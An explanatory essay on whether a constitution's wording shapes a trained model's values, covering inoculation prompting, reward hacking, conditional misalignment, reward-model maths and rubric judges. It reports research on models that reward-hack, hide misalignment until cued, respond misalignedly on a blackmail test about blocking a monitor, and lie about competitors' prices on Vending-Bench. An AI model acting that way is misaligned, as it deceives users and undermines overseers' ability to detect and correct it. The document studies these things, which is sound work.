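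Riché and Warncke's results partly support this. In some of their seven setups, irrelevant training prompts, such as one beginning "Honey never spoils", achieved a large part of the effect of a real inoculation prompt. When they varied the wording of the real prompt, the wanted behavior often returned, but in many cases so did the unwanted behavior. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection against broad misalignment. Rephrasing worked better when a model was learning to answer in French but not playfully, where it restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. Each result came from one seed, and Riché and Warncke still think that genuine inoculation causes most of the effect when the method succeeds.

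*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) includes a similar comparison on a sports task, with results averaged over three seeds per model. In the table, leakage (from 0 to 1) measures how much of the unwanted behavior remains in ordinary use, and retention is the percentage of the wanted behavior that the model keeps.

| Model | Leakage: no prompt | Leakage: fixed prompt | Leakage: rephrased prompts | Retention: no prompt | Retention: fixed prompt | Retention: rephrased prompts |
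|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.285 | 0.645 | 89.7% | 19.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemma | 0.769 | 0.194 | 0.220 | 94.5% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| OLMo | 0.425 | 0.424 | 0.564 | 49.5% | 25.8% | 45.2% |

Qwen's results fit Riché and Warncke's account well, since varying the wording brought back much of both behaviors. Varying it made little difference for Gemma. The fixed prompt did not protect OLMo, and the rephrased prompts led to somewhat more leakage. Paraphrasing does affect trained models, but the effect comes from varying the wording during training. Replacing one fixed sentence with another would still give the model a fixed cue.

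A model can also keep the unwanted behavior and show it again under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models could pass ordinary tests but give misaligned answers when a system prompt resembled the one from training, even if it had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had seen this with the prompt "You write secure code." In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the training prompt or replacing its key word with a synonym often brought the behavior back, though the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, for two behaviors and two sizes of Qwen model, similarity in the model's internal state was a better predictor than similar wording of which prompts would bring the behavior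 back.

### A belief taught beforehand

Developers can't add a sentence to the training prompts when someone else controls the training. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could protect a model in advance by teaching it that reward hacking is acceptable. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests, then put it through the same reinforcement learning as before.

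The model seemed to have learned the idea. It described hacking more favorably than the original Llama did, even after another model had argued against the idea for several turns, and it rated its own hacked answers more favorably too. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the document-trained model would have all four of the highest scores only once in 126 times.

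Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. On the blackmail test, which gives the model a chance to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, the documents alone raised the rate of misaligned responses from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and they note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Excluding that test, the scores were much closer before reinforcement learning but still moved apart during it.

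| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Documents presenting hacking as acceptable | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

In another experiment, documents did affect later training. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which models that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone had much effect on the model's ethics, but together they made it clearly more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character that a model probably learned from its original training text. They tested only one model and one set of coding tasks, and a developer could use far more documents.

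Inoculation prompts still reduced misalignment in the model that had read the documents, although the prompt that merely permitted hacking was unreliable. So a sentence in the training prompt can add something that the taught belief doesn't provide. This is probably because the sentence is present each time training rewards a hack, so the model is obeying the prompt when it hacks. A belief has an effect at that moment only if the model uses it when writing the answer. Khursheed and colleagues' models, which could cite the reasons for their rules but behaved much the same without them, may have had a similar problem.

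The sentence is also absent after training, so any bad habit tied to it may show up less. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models without inoculation also trained with a special prompt, which described the hacks neutrally.

A sentence in the training prompt can work better if the model has already learned what it refers to. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. If the prompt during fine-tuning was "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob afterwards, but if the prompt was neutral, it spoke German even as Bob. "You are Alice" had no such effect on a model that hadn't first learned who Alice was.

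The documents and the inoculation prompts may also have differed in what they permitted. In a sample document that Jose and Stastny published, the admirable AI finds a loophole and reports it to its developers, while the prompts allowed or requested the hack. A model could accept everything in that document and still treat an unreported hack as cheating, though its favorable ratings of its own hacked answers count against this explanation.

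## Why do some wording changes fade in training while others grow?

An inoculation prompt is present every time training rewards an answer, but a principle in a constitution usually affects the model only through intermediate steps, such as a judge's preferences, a preference model's scores, or answers that another model wrote. Some of these steps shrink the effect of a changed word and others magnify it, so it is hard to predict an edit's effect from its size.

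### From a verdict to a reward

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A user asks how many painkillers are safe to take. Answer A gives the usual dose and suggests checking with a pharmacist, while answer B gives only the dose. The judge prefers A with a probability of 0.70 under the original wording of a principle and 0.65 under a rewording.

A preference model has to turn such probabilities into a score for each answer. Most use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a method from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives each answer a reward $r$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

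$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} \quad\text{so}\quad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Equal rewards give each answer an even chance. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85, and 0.65 to one of about 0.62, so the rewording lowers the gap by about 0.23.

That result assumes the judge applies this one principle to every comparison. In the original Constitutional AI, the preference model had no information about which of the sixteen principles the judge had used, so it could at best learn the average probability across them. If the other fifteen principles still give A a probability of 0.70, the average falls only to about 0.697 and the gap shrinks by about 0.015, less than a tenth of the change when the judge uses this principle alone.

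The judge's starting confidence matters too. A drop from 0.99 to 0.94 is also five points, but it lowers the gap by 1.84, eight times as much as the drop from 0.70 to 0.65. A rewording that slightly lowers the judge's confidence in nearly certain verdicts can therefore change the rewards a lot without reversing any of them.

Recording only the judge's choice would erase the change at this stage. Bai and colleagues' clamping would also erase it, because it turns both 0.70 and 0.65 into 0.60.

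### From a reward to an answer

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out this goal together with the Bradley-Terry step. The goal has an exact solution, which Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write in essentially this form:

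$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula divides the reward by $\beta$ and then takes the exponential, a small $\beta$ turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

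Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Lowering the gap by 0.23 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 0.10. With sixteen principles, the gap falls by 0.015 and the factor is about 0.86. So the same edit cuts the odds by about 90 percent or about 14 percent, depending on how many other principles there are.

Even a tenfold cut may be hard to see. The table continues the invented example and assumes that A and B are the only possible answers.

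| Chance of A before training | After training, original wording | Reworded, only principle | Reworded, one of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% | 99.80% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 83.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.1% | 82.7% | 32.8% | 80.5% |

In the top row, training has turned the judge's mild preference into near-certainty under either wording. A tester with a few hundred questions wouldn't notice the difference between the wordings, but a widely used model would give answer B about ten times as often under one as under the other. In the bottom row, the starting model hardly ever suggests a pharmacist, and whether the trained model usually does depends on the same rewording.

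Some experimental evidence supports this kind of amplification. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which a user hints at a false belief. They collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public preference models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored better, and rarer on the others.

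However, the formula magnifies random differences as well as those caused by rewording. Two preference models trained on the same labels with different seeds will score answers slightly differently, and a gap of 0.015 could easily be smaller than that noise.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training with a perfect preference model. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real preference models learn from a limited number of comparisons, that training uses limited computing power, and that the model being trained can't represent every possible set of probabilities. Developers may also stop training well before the end point, which would leave less time for a small difference in reward to grow.

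A preference model also has to generalize, so it mostly learns patterns that recur across many pairs of answers rather than storing a separate gap for each pair. If the rewording makes the judge favor referrals to pharmacists slightly less across thousands of health questions, the preference model may learn to give lower scores to referrals to experts in general, including on legal questions where the judge's verdicts never changed. A shift on the painkiller question alone would probably have no effect.

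Making $\beta$ very small causes a different problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with tasks where an answer either passes or fails. In theory, training should keep the starting model's variety among the answers that pass. The paper predicts that an imperfect model with a small $\beta$ will instead concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. If chance decides which answers remain, two runs could differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the wording.

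Some training methods also rescale the rewards. In *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The method then replaces each reward $r_i$ with an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Vojnovic and Yun point out that in a group of two answers, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their scores. A rewording that lowers the gap from 0.85 to 0.62 would therefore change nothing. But if the two answers are almost tied, a rewording that moves the gap from 0.01 to −0.01 swaps their advantages. In larger groups, a rewording has no effect if it shrinks every gap in the same proportion, but it does have an effect if it shrinks only some of them.

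A pipeline that keeps only the ranking of the answers discards small changes in confidence and gives full weight to changes in order. For that kind of training, a judge's flip rate is the more useful measure.

### A charter against 164 examples

The calculation also leaves out the rest of the training data, which may include examples that conflict with the constitution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measured how well one charter held up against such examples.

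The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Under the charter, clerks must rule out any crew that lacks the necessary skills or has already made three voyages that week. Among the remaining crews, they should favor the one with the fewest voyages that year, using several tie-breakers if needed. The charter's rules don't involve cost, while the rival rule is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

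The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about the charter. After teaching it to follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules lead to the same crew, so the examples teach the task without showing which rule the clerk is using. A control model was trained on unrelated documents and then given the same fine-tuning. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the clerk violates the charter by picking the cheapest crew.

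The table shows how often each model followed the charter in new cases where the two rules disagreed.

| Documents the model had read | All examples fit both rules | 2 percent of examples favor profit |
|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% |

The advantage from training on documents about the charter fell from 53 points to 8. Training on more documents hardly helped, since a model trained on a billion tokens of them still fell from 89 to 17 percent. In two smaller Gemma models, the charter documents gave no clear advantage after the 164 examples.

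The model that now chose crews for profit could still describe the charter as accurately as before. It recited the rules when asked how it would pick a crew, and in other situations it was about as likely as before to favor following a rule over making money. In conversation alone, the two models would have seemed nearly identical. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a Gemma model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

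The 164 contrary examples, all favoring profit, made up only 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, but the other 98 percent gave training no reason to prefer either rule. The contrary examples also came last and had the same form as the test. The effect worked in the other direction too. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, but only 46 percent of the time when 2 percent of its examples favored the charter.

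Documents can offer more protection when the rest of the examples support them. The same researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a Qwen model was trained on documents about its specification and then on examples of the specified behavior. When they reversed 2 percent of those examples, its rate of misaligned behavior rose from 6 to 31 percent. Without the documents, the rate was 65 percent. At 20 percent reversed, however, the model with the documents was as misaligned as the model it had started from.

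Assigning imaginary crews is much simpler than being honest or careful. But a 77-point fall is unlikely to be chance, even though most conditions had only one training run, and the pattern held in models of three sizes.

If 164 examples can override the whole charter, they would presumably override a new phrasing of one clause, though the researchers never reworded the charter. The result also suggests how a rewording could have a large effect. Suppose a developer generates training answers with the constitution in the prompt, and a new wording changes 2 percent of them. If those are the cases where two principles conflict, the changed answers may be the only ones that teach the model which principle takes priority.

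### Rules described but never shown

Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the charter, but in which only five of these clauses decided the outcome. The other two, including the limit of three voyages a week, appeared only in the documents.

The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. Reading about the two undemonstrated clauses raised compliance with them from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the larger Gemma model, which is still too low to rely on.

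Models seem to have learned partly by example even from the documents they were trained on. About half of the documents worked through a specific assignment, while the rest discussed the charter in general terms. When the fine-tuning examples fitted both rules, the usual mix of the two kinds raised charter-following in a smaller Gemma model from 22 to 65 percent. The general documents alone raised it only to 37 percent.

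Rules can also fade when later training examples don't demonstrate them. The researchers invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language Python with odd rules such as writing AND and OR in capitals. After training on text about it, GLM-4.5-Air used four of these rules in 75 percent of the problems designed to call for them. The rate fell to 50 percent after further training on about a thousand examples that never used those four rules. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the rate fell from 48 to 9 percent.

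Rewording a clause that no training example illustrates is therefore unlikely to have a large or lasting effect. Such an effect is more likely when the text determines the examples, as it did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, where Claude rewrote its draft answers according to the constitution.

### From sentences to scored items

A judge that scores answers needs more specific criteria than an essay provides. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a quotation from the source, a scale and notes for the judge.

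One passage says that Claude should "remain firm" when someone makes a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one of its absolute limits. Claude may admit that the argument is interesting or that it has no immediate answer to it. The item built from this passage has three levels:

- **0:** The answer holds firm, or nobody has made such an argument.
- **1:** The answer wavers in words, for example by suggesting an exception "just this once", but doesn't cross the line.
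- **2:** The answer crosses the line or comes close.

When the reward is a weighted sum of scores, the penalty for wavering is exactly half the penalty for crossing the line. That ratio comes from the scoring scale, not the constitution, so training with a different scale based on the same sentences would produce a somewhat different model.

The items then went through several rounds of revision. Gaebler and colleagues split any item that mixed separate behaviors. For example, "political balance" became one item for how well an answer argues the left-leaning side and another for the right-leaning side. GPT-5.4-mini scored a fixed set of answers repeatedly, and other models reworded the items it applied inconsistently. The constitution's phrasing was therefore only one of several influences on the final wording the judge read.

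The reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

where $s_i$ is the answer's score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the item's weight. To set the weights, the researchers gave a model the full constitution and had it rank several answers to each question. They then found the weights that best predicted those rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they selected the answer with the highest reward for each training question and fine-tuned the model on these answers. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss-20b.

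Changing the weights had large effects, even though the wording of the constitution and the rubric stayed the same. When the researchers rewarded conservative arguments more and liberal ones less, all three models' answers moved to the right, even on subjects left out of the training, such as abortion and guns. Between the extreme settings, Gemma and Qwen covered at least the full range of political leanings found in the existing models used for comparison. Putting more weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful and more willing to help with harmful requests.

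In a system like this, a paraphrase matters only if it changes an item, a score or a weight. "Serious harm" and "grave damage" might well produce the same item, in which case the difference would disappear before training began. A new phrasing might instead lead the converting model to write two items rather than one, which would double the idea's influence if every item had equal weight. Gaebler and colleagues converted only one version of the constitution, so they didn't test either possibility.

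They did find that a rubric can block a change in the judge's preferences. In a task about recommending jobs, they altered a growing share of the preferences to favor stereotypes, such as suggesting jobs held mostly by men to people with men's names. Ordinary preference models learned this bias and passed it on to the trained model. With the rubric, the trained model's recommendations barely changed. One rubric item penalized treating people differently by gender, but no item measured which gender an answer favored, so the reward could hardly represent the stereotype.

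### The judge's existing preferences

Even a judge with the whole constitution in its prompt may keep preferences from its own training. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, but when Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that Gemma tended to rank more sycophantic answers higher among those with the same scores on everything else. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for gpt-oss, though all three models had the same text and the same procedure.

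The evidence is limited because there was only one fit per model. Gemma also did the scoring, so errors in its scores could have distorted the weight, and sycophantic answers may share some attractive quality that the rubric doesn't measure. But the simplest explanation is that Gemma already favored agreeable answers and a long document wasn't enough to change that. If so, rewording the document's sentences about flattery probably wouldn't have changed much either.

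Changing the weight worked better. The researchers added a penalty for sycophancy and measured how much each trained model's rating of the same text changed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The difference shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training used only poems and mathematical solutions.

### The questions used in training

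A principle also has little effect on training unless the questions make it relevant. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of their 329 items, mainly because scores on the others hardly varied across their four sets of questions, which covered politics, harmful requests, feedback on people's work, and recommendations. To be kept, an item generally needed scores that varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applied to a tenth of the answers. The other 240 items had no direct effect on the reward, so rewriting the passages behind them would have had little effect on these models, except perhaps through the rankings that set the weights. With questions about, say, following an employer's instructions, different passages would have mattered.

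The answers also have to differ in the relevant trait, as Kundu and colleagues suspected. Shapira and colleagues show that this is because training can reward a trait only by comparing an answer that has it with one that lacks it.

They also show that the change in behavior depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. This product is largest at 50 percent and close to zero when the model nearly always or almost never shows the trait. For example, the diluted rewording multiplies the odds of mentioning a pharmacist by 0.86. This lowers the rate to 46 percent for a model that would otherwise mention one 50 percent of the time, but only to 98.8 percent for a model that would otherwise do so 99 percent of the time.

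A developer can check for this before training by having the judge score the same pairs of answers under both wordings and looking at where its preferences differ. Small differences scattered across unrelated questions, in both directions, will probably fade. A few hundred differences that all favor the same side of one unsettled question deserve more attention, even in a dataset of many thousands.

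## When is it right to say that a constitution shaped a model's values?

Developers describe the connection between a constitution and a finished model in simple terms, despite the many steps between them. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, it wrote that the constitution's "content directly shapes Claude's behavior".

The constitution reaches Claude mainly through training data and rewards, so "directly" is a slightly odd word for its influence. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of an online course on training language models, describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution as an input to training, not a statement of how the trained model behaves. Anthropic's own caveats fit that description. The company warned that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document and that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

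Anthropic also made the bolder claim that explaining the reasons behind its constitution's guidance makes good values more likely to develop in training. The company thinks a model has to understand why it should behave in a certain way to handle situations nobody foresaw. It gives the example of a model trained on the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics," which might come to see itself as something that follows procedure instead of helping people, and then behave that way elsewhere too. Anthropic kept a few firm rules because they make behavior easier to predict and test.

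### The defenders and the critics

On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Amanda Askell, the philosopher who is the constitution's main author, explained how Anthropic uses the text in training. Some training teaches Claude what the document says. For supervised learning, Claude receives the whole text and thinks through how to apply it in a particular conversation. For reinforcement learning, Claude judges which of two responses fits the constitution better, and that judgment becomes the reward. The text could therefore plausibly influence Claude's behavior through this training. Askell also said that relying on judgment seems to work better in practice than strict rules, but gave no figures.

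In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, an interview by Valentine (2026), Askell said developers should at least teach models to be good the way they teach people. On this view, the constitution explains Claude's situation and what matters so that Claude can use good judgment in hard cases.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, gave the most developed defense in a talk at Yale, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). He distinguishes a constitution that works as *law*, where the model keeps checking what the document would have it do, from one that works as *character*, where the model has taken on the values and acts on them without consulting anything. He compares the second case to a good upbringing. People whose parents taught them honesty don't keep asking what their mother would want, and they wouldn't become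 liars if she changed her mind.

Anthropic aims for character, partly because of what it calls the persona-selection model. On this view, a language model first learns to predict human writing, which involves inferring what sort of person would have written a given text. Later training selects and develops one of these personas. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code behaves as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. A constitution, on this view, is a long description of a good character for the model to become. However, Carlsmith told the audience that none of the evidence was "remotely rigorous" enough for decisions with such high stakes.

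In *The Code Is Not the Law* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Ralph Schroeder of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that this way of talking misleads people. They say nobody can know Claude's character as they know a person's, since Anthropic's own researchers describe models as opaque and warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its actual reasoning. They also argue that the talk of virtue hides who holds the power. Anthropic writes, interprets and revises the document and decides how to apply it, and the vaguer the virtues are, the more depends on whoever defines them.

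Their best example is Claude's use by the US armed forces. An Anthropic spokesperson said that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The company's court filings described Claude in government settings as less prone to refuse certain requests.

The objection about power is serious, but if anything it depends on the text affecting Claude, because a company would gain nothing by swapping constitutions if its model stayed the same. The objection about character is to the idea that training on the text gives Claude *values*. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "shaped" has at least four meanings, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

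| Claim | Comparison that would support it |
|---|---|
| The training process changed the model's behavior | The same model with and without that training |
| The document's content changed it | Models trained in the same way on documents that make different demands |
| The exact wording changed it | Models trained on several paraphrases, with several seeds for each |
| The result is a stable value | One model's actions in many situations, under pressure and after further training |

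### The training process

Researchers can easily show that training with a constitution changes behavior. Del Pinal and colleagues' small model became far safer after this training, whichever constitution they used.

Outside evidence suggests that the constitution shaped Claude's values. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer Claude models, trained on it, were much less likely to break them than older ones. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways, including their general ability and the rest of their training, so the comparison can't isolate even the effect of training on the constitution.

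One simple check would be to score the same models on another company's rules, such as OpenAI's model specification. If newer Claude models had improved just as much on those rules, general progress would be the more likely explanation.

The number 205 also depends on interpretation. Askell told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the document draws few hard lines and that a strict violation would have to be pretty egregious. Carlsmith similarly said that in many cases you can't tell from the text what Claude will do. Someone had to turn passages about weighing considerations into rules that a model can break, and another team might have written different rules.

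### The document's content

To show that a constitution's content matters, researchers have to change what it requires and keep everything else the same. *Side Effects of Character Training* lays out a good design for this, a grid of scores in which $A_{ij}$ measures how well a model trained on constitution $j$ does when judged against constitution $i$. The diagonal cells, where $i = j$, measure how well each model learned its own constitution. The other cells show side effects, such as a model trained to be humorous becoming less honest.

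The grid is useful because a high score on the diagonal proves little by itself. If $n$ is the number of constitutions, a simple estimate of how much the content of constitution $i$ contributed is

$$E_i = A_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}$$

Suppose a model trained on a constitution about kindness scores 80 for kindness. If models trained on constitutions about caution and curiosity score 78 and 76, the content of the kindness constitution added only about 3 points, and the rest came from something the three models share. If the other two models score 40 and 50 instead, the content of the kindness constitution added 35 points.

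Experiments on open models already provide good evidence that content *can* have this kind of effect. Khursheed and colleagues' model learned to choose the cheeses on its list, which nobody would expect from better training in general. The models that Del Pinal and colleagues trained on opposed ethical theories also diverged.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fill in such a grid for Claude, and a close match between Claude's behavior and its constitution is weaker evidence than it looks that the constitution shaped its values. Much of the document describes behavior that nearly every developer wants, such as honesty and refusing to help with bioweapons. A model trained on another company's text would presumably refuse to help with bioweapons too.

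More distinctive demands make better tests. Carlsmith mentions several:

- Claude should not tell even white lies, a rule that stops just short of an absolute ban.
- It should refuse to help anyone, Anthropic included, to concentrate power in problematic ways.
- It may refuse work it objects to, but it should not resist when Anthropic legitimately decides to shut it down.

If Claude refuses to praise an ugly sweater while comparable models gush over it, the constitution becomes a more likely cause. (Some other part of Claude's training might still have taught it the same thing.)

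Anthropic's own experiments come closer, but they leave room for other explanations. Kutasov and colleagues had no control in which Claude rewrote the training answers to follow a different text. Anthropic's researchers also found that training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably worked surprisingly well. Such stories needn't contain anything specific to Claude's constitution, so perhaps any rich and attractive portrait of a good AI would have much of the same effect.

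The military models might be the most informative comparison, if Anthropic did train them on a different constitution. But differences in system prompts, contracts or other training could also explain why they refuse less, and outsiders can't test the models.

Anthropic has probably made some comparisons of this sort internally. When it introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024, it said the method relied on researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior" (quoted in RLHF Book). If the researchers kept revising the traits or the data until they liked the result, the model fits the traits partly because of those revisions, and not only because of the text.

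### The exact wording

Anthropic's sentence is about the constitution's content, so the company isn't committed to the view that the exact words matter. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle whether they do, and the closest experiments had mixed results. A seven-word edit to a rubric made no clear difference, but changing one verb in an inoculation prompt did.

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Askell, for Anthropic, soon confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. This is strong evidence that the training data included the text itself and not just a summary, since a model can hardly recite what it has never seen. But it is evidence that Claude remembered the document, not that the document shaped its values. The clerks in the invented trading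 world could also recite their charter, and they still picked the cheapest crew.

Carlsmith said that when the constitution asks Claude to be ethical, "ethical" in some sense means whatever Claude takes it to mean while generating the training data. If so, a paraphrase should produce roughly the same data and model as long as Claude reads it the same way, but a small edit could matter a good deal if it changes that reading. The same words might also produce a somewhat different Claude if a different model generated the data.

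A new Claude model's values can't be attributed entirely to the constitution, because an existing Claude, with whatever values it already has, interprets the text that is supposed to give its successor good values. If the new model turns out honest, the constitution may have made it so, or the old model may have passed on its own idea of honesty when interpreting the text.

The claim about giving reasons lies somewhere between content and wording, and the evidence for it is mixed.

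### Claude's favorite words

A few weeks after Anthropic published the constitution, a Claude user argued in an online post that its wording had affected how Claude talks, and may have had worse effects. Users had noticed that Claude said "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" very often. The user compared word frequencies in the constitution with those in ordinary English and found "genuinely" among the most overused words. Askell and colleagues write in the constitution that Anthropic wants Claude to be "genuinely helpful", and the word "honesty" appears there 34 times by the user's count.

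The user also pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. In that test, newer Claude models lied about their competitors' prices and seemed fixated on monopolies. The constitution covers honesty and dangerous concentrations of power at length, and the user suggested that repeating these words might have made the matching vices more prominent in the model.

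Other people replied with a series of objections, and most of them are good:

- Anthropic was expanding reinforcement learning at the same time, and its models were getting better at noticing tests. Either could have changed how Claude behaves.
- A more capable model, trained harder to achieve goals, may simply compete harder in something that looks like a business game.
- Language models pick up verbal habits all the time, with or without a constitution.
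- The influence may run the other way. An earlier Claude that already liked "genuinely" could have put the word into the constitution.
- Nobody outside Anthropic knew for certain which draft had trained which model. The version that Weiss extracted was much shorter than the published one, and Anthropic had used constitutions of some kind for years, so the "before" models weren't free of them.

The point about reversed influence has some factual basis, because Askell and colleagues credit several Claude models as contributors to the constitution. The user conceded that greater capability might explain the misconduct on Vending-Bench, but still found it notable that virtuous vocabulary and bad behavior had increased together.

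Claude's values may well have changed after its constitution did, but comparing the versions before and after can't show why. Anything that changed between the two versions could be the cause, and the constitution is merely the part that outsiders can read.

The narrower idea, that the constitution caused the verbal habit, is quite plausible. If Claude writes large numbers of training texts with the constitution in context, a word the constitution uses often could easily spread into them, and a judge asked which answer better fits the constitution might favor the one with similar wording. But the habit only partly matches the document's vocabulary. The user's list of the document's most distinctive words includes "genuinely", but it has "honesty" rather than "honestly" and omits "straightforward".

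Anyone could use the same list to run a test, because it also contains "insofar", "latitude" and "holistic", which have little to do with sincerity. If Claude overuses those words too, compared with other companies' models on the same questions, leakage from the text becomes more likely. If it overuses only the words that make a speaker sound sincere, an ordinary verbal tic is the better guess. Older Claude models could help show whether the document influenced the habit or the reverse, since a habit that predates the long document can't have come from it.

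Only Anthropic could run the decisive test, which is to replace "genuinely" with "really" throughout the constitution, train several models on each version, and count how often they say "genuinely". If the habit disappeared with the word, the constitution's exact wording would have shaped Claude's behavior. But the test would only show an effect on how Claude speaks, and saying "honestly" often doesn't show that a model is honest.

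### A stable value or a habit of speech

We can talk about a model's values without deciding whether it has experiences. The practical question is whether a trait such as honesty is consistent across situations and predicts what the model does, including when honesty has drawbacks and nobody has mentioned ethics. A questionnaire can't establish this, because rephrasing a question slightly can reverse the model's answer.

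Klaassen and Schroeder are right that Claude's account of its own motives isn't good evidence either. But their objection proves less than they suggest. People can't look inside a friend to check their honesty, so they judge character mostly from conduct, which is also evidence about a model. One weakness in the comparison is that a friend will still be the same person next year, while the next Claude will be a newly trained model whose character has to be checked again.

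Some evidence from open models is encouraging. *Open Character Training* measured changes in character through revealed preferences, meaning what a model chooses rather than how it describes itself. The changes were clear and broad, and they held up better against prompts designed to break them than changes made by two alternative methods. A habit of phrasing alone probably would not change a model's choices in this way.

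Trained behavior withstands a hostile prompt more easily than it withstands further training. The model in the trading world soon stopped following its charter when later training examples contradicted it. Few people would call a commitment stable if a couple of hundred bad examples could reverse it, although some human values also give way under pressure.

One reply to the post about Claude's vocabulary suggested that training on a constitution might teach a model to avoid something because the constitution forbids it, without teaching it to care about the thing itself. The model would then behave well in situations it associated with the constitution and less well elsewhere, much as some inoculated models misbehave only under prompts that resemble their training. In Carlsmith's terms, it would have learned a law when its developers wanted to give it a character. A suitable test would present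 the same temptation in two settings, one that resembles a safety exercise and one that doesn't, such as a dull spreadsheet task.

### What sensitivity to wording implies

A constitution can shape a model's values even if rewording the whole document wouldn't change the model. Someone who understands a rule will follow it the same way however it is phrased, and a model that learned the constitution's meaning should do the same.

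Suppose researchers train separate models on a constitution that bans white lies, on paraphrases of it, and on an otherwise similar text that encourages kind white lies. They measure how often each model tells white lies. The table gives the average gap between two models' rates, in percentage points, for three hypothetical outcomes.

| Models compared | The meaning was learned | The text did little | Accidents of wording did a lot |
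|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different seeds | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Texts with opposite demands | 41 | 3 | 18 |

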